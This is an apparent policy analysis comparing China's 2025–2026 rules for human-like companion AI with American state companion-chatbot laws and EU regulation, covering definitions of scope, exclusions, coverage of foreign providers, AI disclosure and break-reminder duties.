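# China's 2025 draft rules for companion AI compared with American and European regulation of emotional chatbots

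## The Chinese draft and the Western laws it is compared with

Companion AI is software that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or confidant. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describe AI companions as chatbots that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and offer personalised, emotionally engaging conversation. Users can customise the companion, and some grow strongly attached to it. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples. People also confide in general-purpose assistants that are not marketed as companions, so lawmakers have trouble deciding which products count as companion AI.

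Companion AI is already in common use. In China, the research institute of the technology company Tencent surveyed 2,903 internet users aged 18 to 40. *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* (Economic Daily, 经济日报, 2026) reports that 94.4% of them had heard of at least one AI social product or feature and that 98.8% of that group had used one, which works out at about 93% of the sample. This broad category includes tools that only assist with social life. In the United Kingdom, Vian Bakir and a colleague screened 1,279 teenagers in 2025 and found that about 79% had used an AI companion, as the colleague wrote in Tech Policy Press. The two surveys cover different age groups and products, so they cannot show which country uses companions more.

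On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published proposed rules for companion AI and invited comments. The draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), roughly "Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like Interactive AI Services (Draft for Comment)", has 32 articles. Article 2 creates the legal category of human-like interactive services, which it defines as products or services for the public in China that use AI to simulate human personality traits, thinking and communication style, and that interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio, video or other means. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the organisation or individual that offers the service.

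### From draft to binding rule

A Chinese draft for comment is not legally binding. The agency publishes a proposed text, collects objections, revises it, and issues the final version as an order. The CAC took comments by email and post for about four weeks, until 25 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the consultation as "processing" from that day until adoption on 10 April 2026.

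By then the CAC had four co-signatories: the National Development and Reform Commission (which handles economic planning), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security, and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The five agencies issued the final measures as joint Order No. 21, as the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) notes in its translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures have been in force since 15 July 2026.

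An order of this type creates a departmental rule. Government agencies write such rules on their own authority to carry out existing laws, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, does not vote on them. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes all of China's AI regulation as a series of departmental rules and lesser normative documents that rest on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 1 of the draft lists eight laws and regulations as its basis, from the Civil Code to the regulations on protecting minors online. The final measures name only four and cover the rest with "and other".

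This procedure is quick. Less than seven months passed between the first publication and the date the measures took effect. The drawback is that the measures rank below laws and administrative regulations, which take precedence under Article 2 of the draft wherever they provide otherwise. The word "interim" in the title does not weaken the measures' force. China's rules on generative AI are also called "interim" and have applied since August 2023.

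The final measures also do not replace those earlier rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must still comply with the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the 2023 regulation on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media) and the generative AI rules. The law firm thinks the agencies saw risks in companion apps, including emotional dependency, that the existing regulations did not fully address.

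Much of the practical content will come later, from technical standards. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that the regulation sets a general duty and a standards committee, TC260, then writes the tests and definitions. The generative AI rules, for example, required companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but did not specify how to measure this. Some months later, TC260 set out how to check training data and model outputs. For the labelling of AI-generated content, the regulation and its national standard took effect on the same day, 1 September 2025. TC260 called for submissions on a standard for human-like AI while the CAC was still revising the draft.

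Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Economic Daily after the final text came out that the measures set only principles and a framework. Zhang said regulators now need to add thresholds that a company can measure itself against.

The text also changed substantially between December and April. For example, the final measures apply only to services with *continuing* emotional interaction and explicitly exclude customer service bots and work assistants. The draft had no such limits. Accounts of "China's companion rules" from early 2026 therefore often describe duties that never took effect in that form.

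### Why China acted

China restricted children's screen time before it turned to companion apps. Minors face tight limits on video games and may not use their phones during school. Mobile internet providers must offer a "minor mode", a restricted version of the service that parents can switch on. The 2023 generative AI rules called for combating addiction to AI, but Singer and Sheehan found this provision vague and unenforced. They regard the draft as the first time China applied its anti-addiction tools to AI systems.

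A more direct precursor appeared in September 2025, three months before the draft, when a Chinese standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, an influential catalogue of AI risks and responses. The framework lists as risks addiction to and dependence on "anthropomorphic" AI products, and the power of these products to influence what users do. "Anthropomorphic" is another translation of the Chinese term for "human-like".

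The third influence came from abroad. Chinese policy discussions of companion AI frequently cite the lawsuit that a Florida mother brought against Character.AI after her son's suicide. China had seen no similarly publicized case when Singer and Sheehan wrote. If their account is right, the CAC was responding largely to harms reported in another country.

There was evidence in China of attachment to AI, though not of harm from it. In the Tencent survey, 56.0% of respondents said they would share a thought that was hard to say aloud with an AI, while 14.4% would share it with a person. Zhang told Economic Daily that human-like services differ in kind from ordinary AI applications because they take the initiative, adapt to the individual and appeal to feelings, and so can build something close to a human relationship. Zhang listed dangers including emotional dependence, estrangement from other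 people and manipulation of a user's beliefs.

Official statements are blander. Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the authorities were moving against growing risks. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites a CAC official who said the aim was the sound development and regulated application of these services.

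The "development" half of that formula is sincere, because the Chinese government wants this industry. Two legal scholars, Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026), note in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the national AI plan of 2017 already called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and that the State Council's "AI+" policy of 2025 calls for faster development of companion-type applications. Article 6 of the draft encourages providers to use the technology to spread culture and keep old people company, once they have shown that it is safe. Bai Runxuan, an analyst at the consultancy CCID, told Economic Daily that the final measures were not an emergency brake and that the industry had reached the point where it needed guardrails.

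The draft also serves purposes beyond child protection and mental health. Article 1's statement of purpose puts national security and the public interest ahead of citizens' rights, and Article 7's list of banned content begins with material that endangers national security. Every Chinese internet regulation has some of this emphasis, but it still distinguishes the draft from the American state laws, which legislators focused on injury to individual users.

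### Whether the drafters borrowed from California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, and the Chinese draft came out that December. Singer and Sheehan compared the two and found several of the same mechanisms. Both texts require a notice that the user is not talking to a human and a reminder to take a break after prolonged use, at three hours in California and two in China. Both also require the chatbot to point users towards help when there is a danger of self-harm. These similarities, they write, "might not be a coincidence", because China's AI policy community follows American regulation closely and often adapts the parts it finds useful.

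That sentence is cautious, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Singer and Sheehan know the Chinese policy world well, but they cite no drafting document and no official who names California as a model. The timing is consistent with California having been one, and so is the attention Chinese experts paid to the Character.AI case, since anyone following the case would probably have come across the legislation it helped to prompt. Dong and Wang draw openly on foreign experience when they propose improvements to the final measures, which shows that Chinese legal scholars study foreign rules. But their article came out after the measures, so it provides little evidence of what the CAC's drafters consulted.

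China's domestic history is a better argument against borrowing than the CAC's notice, which cites only Chinese laws. An agency has to cite the statutes that give it authority, wherever its ideas come from. After years of gaming limits, the regulator did not need California's example to think of a time reminder. The standards body had also named dependence on human-like AI as a risk before Newsom signed SB 243, although the bill had been public for months by then.

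The Chinese reminder is for every user, while California's three-hour reminder is for minors only, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a review by a firm that tracks state legislation. The draft would also have required a human employee to take over a conversation in which a user clearly raised suicide, a requirement with no equivalent in SB 243.

The requirements the two texts share are fairly general. Both require providers to tell users they are talking to a machine, interrupt long sessions, and refer users in danger to help. Regulators who had read about the same deaths could have arrived at these requirements independently. There is good evidence that American events shaped China's view of the problem. It is plausible but unproven that the CAC copied particular provisions. If it did, it had few laws to choose from, since only New York and California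 had companion chatbot laws in place when the draft appeared.

### The Western instruments and their status

In the United States, state law governs these products. The usual term is "companion chatbot", which MultiState defines as an AI system designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship by conversing naturally, remembering earlier exchanges and sustaining discussion of the user's personal life or emotional well-being. State definitions differ, some widely. The company responsible for the service is called the "operator". Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Chatbot laws* that the operator is whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, even if another firm built the underlying model.

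New York's law was the first to take effect, on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Eichen and Leong counted eleven states with such laws in June 2026, with a twelfth law awaiting the governor's signature in Hawaii. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve on 1 September. Only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then; the other nine start in 2027. Washington State's governor, Bob Ferguson, signed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

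Two of the twelve states have since legislated again. In September 2026 Newsom signed further chatbot restrictions in California to protect children (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). On 28 October New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a bill against "unsafe" companion features for under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The bill's number is S 9051B/A 10379C (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

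Some lists give higher totals because they include other kinds of chatbot. In late August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed sixteen enacted laws in fifteen states, including some on chatbots that offer mental health support.

Congress has passed nothing comparable, though several bills have advanced partway. HR 7757, the KIDS Act, was the furthest along in Gluck and Fryc's tracker, having passed the House of Representatives. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025. President Trump has warned the states not to regulate AI.

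| Instrument | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companion law (S 3008C) | Effective 5 November 2025 | In force |
| California, SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Hawaii, SB 3001 | 2026 | In force |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 2026 | Enacted; takes effect in 2027 |
| Colorado HB 1263, Connecticut SB 5, Georgia SB 540, Idaho SB 1297, Iowa SF 2417, Nebraska LB 525, Rhode Island S 2195 | 2026 | Enacted; take effect in 2027 |
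| California, further chatbot legislation for children | September 2026 | Enacted |
| New York, S 9051B/A 10379C | 28 October 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Congress, HR 7757 (KIDS Act) | 2026 | Bill; through the House by late August |
| US Congress, S 4407 (CHATBOT Act) and S 4199 (Youth AI Privacy Act) | 2026 | Bills; through Senate committee by late August |
| EU, AI Act | 2024 | In force; duties start in stages |
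| EU, General Data Protection Regulation | Applicable since May 2018 | In force |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Fully applicable since February 2024 | In force |
| EU, Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | 2005 | In force |
| EU, KIDS Act | 17 September 2026 | Commission proposal |
| EU, Digital Fairness Act | 11 November 2026 | Commission proposal |

The European Union has no law specific to companion chatbots. Negreiro and Anaç noted this in May 2026, and it was still true in December. Some general legislation may cover these services: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. The AI Act bans certain manipulative practices and, since 2 August 2026, has required that chatbot users be told they are dealing with a machine. Duball mentions this date alongside the Chinese one in *China's regulation on AI companions takes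 force*. But Roeingh (2026) argues in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the AI Act's drafters did not have people forming relationships with software in mind.

Two proposals could change this. The first is the EU KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the American bill of the same name. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is mainly about children's access to social media, but its Article 14 would set design rules for AI companions and for general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh calls these Europe's first rules for AI companions.

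The second proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, concerns consumer law. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The directive already prohibits misleading and aggressive conduct by any trader, including one that sells a chatbot subscription. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would also prohibit traders from designing online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, and its rules would start to apply twelve months after entry into force. The post reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not yet taken positions as of mid-November.

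Even if both proposals pass unchanged, the rules written for companion apps will cover only services that minors can reach. A companion app that actually keeps minors out would still be subject only to the general laws.

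## Which chatbots the rules cover

Article 2 limited every duty in the draft to AI services that simulate a person and interact emotionally with users. The draft did not define "emotional interaction", and Article 2 set no minimum length of use and exempted no type of product.

### Why the draft could reach nearly every chatbot

Most public chatbots write much as people do, so the requirement to simulate human traits excludes very few of them from the rules. The requirement of emotional interaction excludes few others because, as Singer and Sheehan point out, most chatbots will engage emotionally when a user prompts them. For example, someone who tells a general assistant about a divorce usually gets a sympathetic answer.

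The structure of the draft also suggested a wide scope. Two articles put extra duties on providers of "emotional companionship services", such as getting a guardian's consent before serving a minor. The draft didn't define this term either, but Singer and Sheehan take it to mean companion apps. If they are right, the rules as a whole had to cover other chatbots too.

Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) read the definition even more broadly, joining its two requirements with "and/or". That wording would cover a chatbot that imitates a person but never touches on feelings, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese sentence, since it describes a single product that does both. Even without the "and/or", the firm's list of AI companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots as affected services is plausible.

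Other commentators were unsure which chatbots the draft covered. Jia and Long (贾维恒 and 龙继伟, 2025), two lawyers at Han Kun, asked in a commentary published four days after the draft whether conversation purely about knowledge or popular science fell outside it. Geopolitechs raised the same doubt about general-purpose text chatbots in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* In its view, a language tutor's status would depend on the purpose of the interaction, the design intent and the depth of the relationship with the user, and a virtual pet would count only if it offered continuing, emotionally oriented interaction.

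CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* placed AI companions and role-playing dialogue inside the draft, provided they were open to the public. Geopolitechs placed speech-to-text tools, image generators and companies' in-house systems outside it. Most of the chatbots that people use fell between these groups and were harder to classify.

Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC meant to regulate all the chatbots its draft could cover. Applied that broadly, the draft's restrictions on training models with users' conversations would have hurt the whole Chinese AI industry, and regulators had spent three years simplifying compliance to protect its competitiveness. They suggested a middle course of applying the rules to a type of behaviour that many products can show, rather than to a category of product. Regulators would then need a precise way to tell when an ordinary conversation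 becomes an emotional one.

### Hong Yanqing's test

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of the standards committee TC260, proposed such a method while the draft was under revision. In Singer and Sheehan's summary, Hong's test has three criteria:

- The system can recognise emotions, and this capability is active at the time.
- The results of the recognition affect what the model produces.
- The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

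A dialogue that meets any two of the criteria counts as emotional interaction. Because the test classifies conversations, the same assistant could fall under the rules in one exchange and outside them in the next. A request for a recipe would not qualify, but a message about a bereavement would if the system detected grief and softened its reply.

Any system that meets the output criterion also meets the recognition criterion, because emotion recognition must be active to affect the output. In practice, a dialogue qualifies if emotion recognition is active and either changes the replies or accompanies an empathetic style. A chatbot with scripted warmth but no emotion recognition would meet only the style criterion and would not qualify.

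The meaning of "active" recognition in a large language model is also uncertain. Such a model picks up a user's mood from the user's words, without a separate component that anyone could switch on or off. If that counts as recognition, almost every sympathetic reply qualifies, and the rules again cover nearly all chatbots. If only a dedicated component counts, a developer could build an absorbing companion on an ordinary language model and stay outside the rules.

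Safety features also complicate the test. A general assistant that detects despair and gives a helpline number would meet two criteria, recognising an emotion and changing its output in response, because of a precaution that regulators want. Without an exception for crisis detection, the test would give providers a reason to omit this feature.

### The final definition

The final measures narrowed the scope by requiring, in Article 2, that the emotional interaction be *continuing*. According to City-Yuwa's translation, a new second paragraph gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples. A third paragraph excludes customer service, answering knowledge questions, work assistants, learning and education, and scientific research.

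These exclusions apply only where the service does not involve continuing emotional interaction. A shop's chatbot that became a customer's regular confidant would no longer be excluded. This requirement also explains an apparent contradiction in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), which named intelligent customer service among the promising fields for human-like services, although the measures had just excluded it.

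Four other Han Kun lawyers (Duan 段志超 and colleagues, 2026) argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the distinction depends mainly on continuity. They say the measures exclude a one-off conversation with a service bot and focus on long-term emotional companionship. They think the exclusions let regulators concentrate on applications where the risk of emotional manipulation is highest.

The new wording still provides no measure of continuity. It is unclear whether a week of nightly conversations is enough, or whether a chatbot that forgets each conversation can have a continuing relationship. Hong's criteria could help define "emotional", but they do not cover duration. Continuity is one of the areas where the measurable thresholds that Zhang Linghan called for would matter most.

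The five agencies also dropped the separate term "emotional companionship services". The draft required only those services to let users leave easily, but the final measures, which cover fewer products, require it of every human-like interactive service.

A product can also fall under related rules. In April 2026 the CAC published draft rules on "digital virtual humans", meaning AI characters with a visible human identity. Duan and colleagues explain that the companion measures concern how an algorithm relates to its user, while the virtual human draft concerns whose identity it appears under. A talking robot for old people could raise both issues as well as physical safety concerns. Because the three regimes overlap, the lawyers advise companies to start with what the product does and then work out which rules apply.

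### American definitions

American legislators also had to choose between covering too many chatbots and covering too few. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found eleven definitional frameworks in the chatbot bills of early 2026. It distinguishes definitions of companion chatbots based on what a system can do, how it behaves, and what its maker intends. The definition in the GUARD Act, a proposed federal law, is based on intent and depends on whether a company designs or markets the system to simulate companionship. The enacted laws rely mainly on capability or behaviour, or do not use companionship as a criterion.

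California's SB 243 is the model for the capability approach. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs. The definition also mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the definition may cover tutors and assistants even if companionship is not their main function. Washington's HB 2225 uses almost the same words but leaves out "social needs".

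These two laws are narrow largely because of their exclusions. California exempts a bot used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. It also exempts video game characters whose replies are limited to the game and who cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Stand-alone voice assistants are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs likely to elicit an emotional response.

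Washington adopted a stricter version of this list. Its exemption for customer service and similar business tools applies only if the bot does not sustain a relationship and generate outputs likely to stir emotion. The final Chinese measures contain a similar but less concrete condition. Washington also exempts educational tools that serve specific, curriculum-aligned objectives and offer no open-ended companionship. Gluck adds that the state defines a user as someone who interacts with the chatbot for personal use, which may exclude workplace tools.

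Oregon's SB 1546 takes the behavioural approach. The system must be designed to simulate a sustained platonic, intimate or romantic relationship, or companionship, and it must do so in three ways:

- It retains information from earlier sessions and from the user's preferences to personalise the interaction and encourage further engagement.
- It asks unprompted questions on emotional topics.
- It sustains a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

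Oregon's definition requires all three conditions, so a chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their troubles but never raises an emotional subject itself is not an "AI companion" there. The state also excludes software that operates solely for education, financial services, customer service or support of patient care in a facility. Voice assistants on stand-alone devices are exempt without further conditions.

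New York used this model first. As in Oregon, a system must have all the features in the definition, which Dong and Wang summarise as personalised memory, initiative in emotional exchanges and continuing dialogue. New York excludes customer service systems that only give information about products, services or accounts, as well as tools for a company's internal use. It also excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. That could exempt a general-purpose assistant sold as a productivity tool. Such an exemption is much harder to get in California because of the word "only" in its rules.

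Eichen and Leong describe the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as the broadest, because they apply to any conversational AI service that is accessible to the general public and primarily simulates human conversation, even if it is not a companion app and cannot sustain a relationship. These laws come closest to what critics feared from the Chinese draft. Under them, no one has to decide what makes a conversation emotional, but companies with no interest in companionship have to check whether they are covered.

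### The European Union's different starting point

The AI Act has no category for companion chatbots. It prohibits some practices, imposes a disclosure duty, and places stricter duties on systems in listed high-risk uses. The rules that apply to a companion app therefore depend on what it does and how it is used.

Two of the prohibitions could matter for companion chatbots. One covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The other covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A product can breach either one without imitating a friend, as a shopping assistant might, and imitating a friend is not in itself a breach.

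The EU AI Act's high-risk category is narrower than Geopolitechs describes. Geopolitechs includes chatbots that tutor children or provide psychological support, but the Act's education entry covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education a person should receive or detect cheating in tests. A psychological support chatbot can be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment, but offering comfort does not by itself make it a medical device. Duan and colleagues reported in April 2026 that members of the European Parliament were pushing to list AI companions explicitly as high-risk.

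Hong's idea of emotion recognition would not transfer easily to European law either. The AI Act regulates emotion recognition, and bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, but defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from *biometric* data, such as a face or voice. A text companion that infers loneliness from what its user writes does not meet this definition.

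### Therapy chatbots

Some American states regulate mental health chatbots separately from companion chatbots. These laws apply when AI is used to offer care, whereas companion laws apply because of the chatbot's relationship with the user. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the 2025 laws of Illinois (HB 1806) and Nevada (AB 406) regulate the use of any AI system in delivering licensed mental or behavioural health services, without defining chatbots. Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, specifically addresses mental health chatbots.

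Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Nevada bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, and from claiming that their AI can provide it. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but requires companies to tell users they are talking to AI and restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information.

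Neither version of China's companion rules contains a comparable limit. Article 31 of the draft required providers in professional fields such as health, finance and law to follow the responsible regulator's rules as well. The final version keeps this requirement but no longer lists law as an example. Neither version of the article reserves any activity for a licensed human, so any such restriction would have to come from health law.

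A Chinese app that offers daily emotional support would probably count as a human-like interactive service, since the final measures list "support" as an example. Economic Information Daily also lists mental health support among the fields these services cover. The provider would then have to meet the companion duties and, if the service amounted to health care, those set by the health regulator. In Illinois, the same app might be unlawful if it offered therapy, regardless of its safeguards.

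### Four products under the definitions

The table shows how each definition, as worded, applies to a role-play companion app, a general assistant that a lonely user confides in every night, a shop's service bot with a friendly persona, and a school tutoring bot.

| Law | Companion app | General assistant | Shop's service bot | School tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft | Yes | Probably | Possibly; no exemption | Possibly; no exemption |
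| Chinese final measures | Yes | Unclear | No, unless it involves continuing emotional interaction | No, unless it involves continuing emotional interaction |
| California | Yes | Probably | No, if used only for customer service | Possibly; no exemption for education |
| Washington | Yes | Probably | No, unless it sustains a relationship and stirs emotion | No, if tied to the curriculum and without open-ended companionship |
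| Oregon | Yes, if it meets all three conditions | Probably not | No, if solely for customer service | No, if solely for education |
| New York | Yes, if it has all three features | Probably not | No, if it only gives product, service or account information | Probably not |
| Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Yes | Yes | Depends on its main function and any state exemption | Depends on public access and any state exemption |
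| AI Act | No companion category; disclosure and bans on manipulation | Same | Same | Same; high-risk if it evaluates learning outcomes |

Companion apps are the simplest case, but even some of these may fall outside the Oregon and New York laws. An app that waits for the user to raise every emotional subject may lack one of the behaviours that the laws' definitions require. A developer could remove unprompted emotional questions from a product and keep its other romantic features. That would make the app somewhat less intrusive, which legislators may welcome, but it would also free the operator from the laws' duties, including those on suicide.

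The laws differ most on general-purpose assistants. California and Washington define the chatbots they cover by what the system can do, so their laws may include a modern assistant that remembers past conversations and can sustain something like a relationship. Oregon and New York require that the system be designed to simulate a relationship and that it take the initiative, so a user confiding in an assistant every night is not enough for the law to apply.

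Whether China's final measures cover a general assistant that a lonely user talks to every night depends on whether "continuing emotional interaction" describes the service offered or what happens between the service and the user. If it describes the service offered, the assistant is not covered, because it provides information and help with work, and one lonely user does not change that. If it describes what happens in use, the nightly conversations count and the exclusion for work assistants no longer applies. The first reading fits the definition's focus on what the provider supplies and Duan and colleagues' advice to classify a product by its functions, but it would leave unprotected a user who may be as dependent as someone with a virtual girlfriend.

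A friendly persona rarely brings a shop's chatbot under the rules by itself, because a first name and a few jokes do not create a lasting relationship. Classification is harder when the conversation broadens. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a service chatbot may also answer general questions or converse more broadly, which makes it unclear when it stops being "used for customer service". California's exemption includes the word "only", so the operator bears the risk if its chatbot goes beyond that use. The Chinese exclusion is more lenient, because general conversation brings a chatbot under the rules only when it becomes both emotional and continuing.

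Whether the rules cover a tutoring chatbot depends largely on how personal the teaching becomes. A tool that only corrects fractions falls outside them almost everywhere. One that remembers a pupil's worries, offers encouragement and chats after the lesson could lose its exemption in Washington, and also in China if it keeps up an emotional exchange with the pupil. California has no exemption for education.

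### What Chinese scholars would change

Dong and Wang find the term "emotional interaction" too abstract even in the final measures. They distinguish it from functional interaction, in which a person talks to a system to get something done, such as asking a government office a question or having a school lesson explained. If the rules covered such services, companies would face needless costs and regulators would have less time for products that foster dependence.

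Dong and Wang's criticism is only partly fair. When they criticise the definition, they do not discuss the paragraph of the final Article 2 that excludes customer service, education and other functional services without continuing emotional interaction. But they are right that the exclusions depend on the same vague phrase as the definition, so the list cannot settle a borderline case.

One proposal lists four indicators of a "continuing emotional relationship". The system interacts with the same user over many rounds, adapts to that user's history and preferences, offers comfort or companionship beyond the task, and has a main purpose other than completing a task. A service need not show all four. These indicators are more practical than Hong's because a regulator could check most of them by looking at a product's features and conversation records, without defining emotion recognition.

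Dong and Wang's suggested legal text is narrower than their indicators. It would cover only services whose main function or characteristic is to establish, maintain or strengthen a continuing emotional relationship. Its examples include AI pets, virtual idols that form lasting bonds with users, non-medical emotional counselling, and simulated relatives, teachers or colleagues. It would add exclusions for game characters that stay within the game and avoid subjects such as self-harm, much as California does. This would give companion companies more certainty, but it would also remove general assistants from the rules almost completely, even when a user confides in one every night.

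Dong and Wang also criticize the final measures for not defining "provider", which the draft did in Article 30. A company that supplies only the underlying model therefore cannot be sure whether it must comply, particularly as Article 11 regulates pre-training, which model suppliers often do. Dong and Wang propose separating direct providers, which serve users, from indirect providers, which supply models or technical interfaces. An indirect provider would be responsible for a companion app's conduct only if it knew or should have known about the use and failed to act.

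American state laws are clearer on this point because they regulate the operator, regardless of who built the model. Oregon and Washington also include companies that control the chatbot or access to it, which Gluck thinks may slightly widen the group of companies covered.

### Whether foreign providers are covered

The draft applied to services for "the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China" and did not specify where the provider had to be. Jia and Long concluded that it could cover services supplied from abroad. The final measures keep the territorial phrase, but Latham & Watkins considers them unlikely to cover offshore providers because they do not mention foreign providers, whereas the 2023 generative AI rules expressly apply to them.

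Both readings are reasonable. The wording bases coverage on where the users are, which favours Jia and Long. But the CAC's earlier regulation had an express clause on foreign services, and the CAC did not repeat it. Although the two firms commented on different versions, the disputed phrase is the same in both.

The practical difference may be small. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* states that the 2023 rules apply to companies offering generative AI to the public in China, wherever they are incorporated. Almost every modern companion runs on generative AI, so a foreign provider with Chinese users has obligations there anyway. The final measures also require app stores to check the safety assessment and filing of human-like services, so a foreign app that doesn't comply locally would be hard to distribute through them. By contrast, Geopolitechs considered a Chinese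 company's app outside the draft if it served only users overseas.

Western laws more clearly cover foreign companies. California, Oregon and Washington each define the operator by reference to users in the state, so a Chinese companion app with users in California falls under that state's SB 243. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Italy's data protection authority has already fined the American company behind Replika €5 million under European data protection law.

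## Telling users they are talking to a machine and reminding them to take a break

China's draft rules, like laws in several American states and the European Union, require companies to tell people when they are talking to AI. This is the clearest overlap between the draft and Western law. Some of these rules also require break reminders, which address a different problem, since people who know a companion is software can still talk to it for too long.

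### How the Chinese rules changed

Article 16 of the draft required every provider to tell users prominently that they were interacting with AI and not with a natural person. Providers also had to show a pop-up or similar message reminding users that the content came from AI. This reminder had to appear when someone first used the service, at each new login, and whenever the provider detected signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Article 17 required providers to use another pop-up to tell users to pause once they had used the service continuously for more than two hours.

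Many phone apps keep people logged in for months, so under the login rule a heavy user could have gone a long time without seeing the pop-up, while someone who logged out after every visit would have seen it each time they returned. The draft also left unclear whether the two-hour prompt would repeat during a longer session.

The final measures combine AI disclosure and break reminders in Article 18. In City-Yuwa's translation, the provider must take effective measures to inform users that they are dealing with an AI service, and must also comply with China's separate duty to label AI-generated content. The five agencies dropped the pop-ups at first use and at login but kept the one for signs of dependence, which only works if the provider can detect dependence.

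The revised rules repeat the two-hour reminder each time continuous use passes another two hours. The reminder is now to mind the time spent, whereas in the draft it was to pause. The repetition makes the rule stricter, or at least clearer, but the new wording is less demanding.

Providers may also deliver the reminder within the conversation instead of in a pop-up. This could help, since people close pop-ups by reflex and may pay more attention to a message from the companion. But the character could also remark fondly that two hours have flown by, which tells the user the time but also gives them a reason to stay. Article 18 does not require the reminder to be separate from the character's dialogue. A provider that deliberately wrote such lines would probably violate Article 10, which forbids making addiction or dependence a goal of the service.

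Both versions require a minor mode whose settings include "regular reality reminders". Neither specifies how often these should appear or what they should contain.

### When American states require a notice

The state laws differ most in whether operators must notify adults. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires notice to adults only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. Oregon's SB 1546 has a similar condition. Gluck calls this a perception-based trigger.

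An app advertised as an "AI girlfriend" probably never meets this condition, so its operator need not tell adult users that they are talking to a machine. The test is what a reasonable person would believe, however attached the user is. A man who has confided in the same character for two years may in practice treat it as a person, but the operator need not remind him that it is software if a reasonable user would know.

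As it stood in July 2025, California's bill would have required a notice before any interaction began and another every three hours for all users, according to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). By the time Newsom signed the bill in October, the recurring notice applied only to users the operator knew to be minors. California and China therefore both ended up requiring fewer identity notices than they first proposed, though China still requires a basic notice for everyone.

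New York requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, regardless of what the users believe. Under section 1702 of its General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the notice must be clear and conspicuous, and may be spoken or written. Operators must give it at the beginning of an interaction, but need not give this opening notice more than once a day. They must also repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

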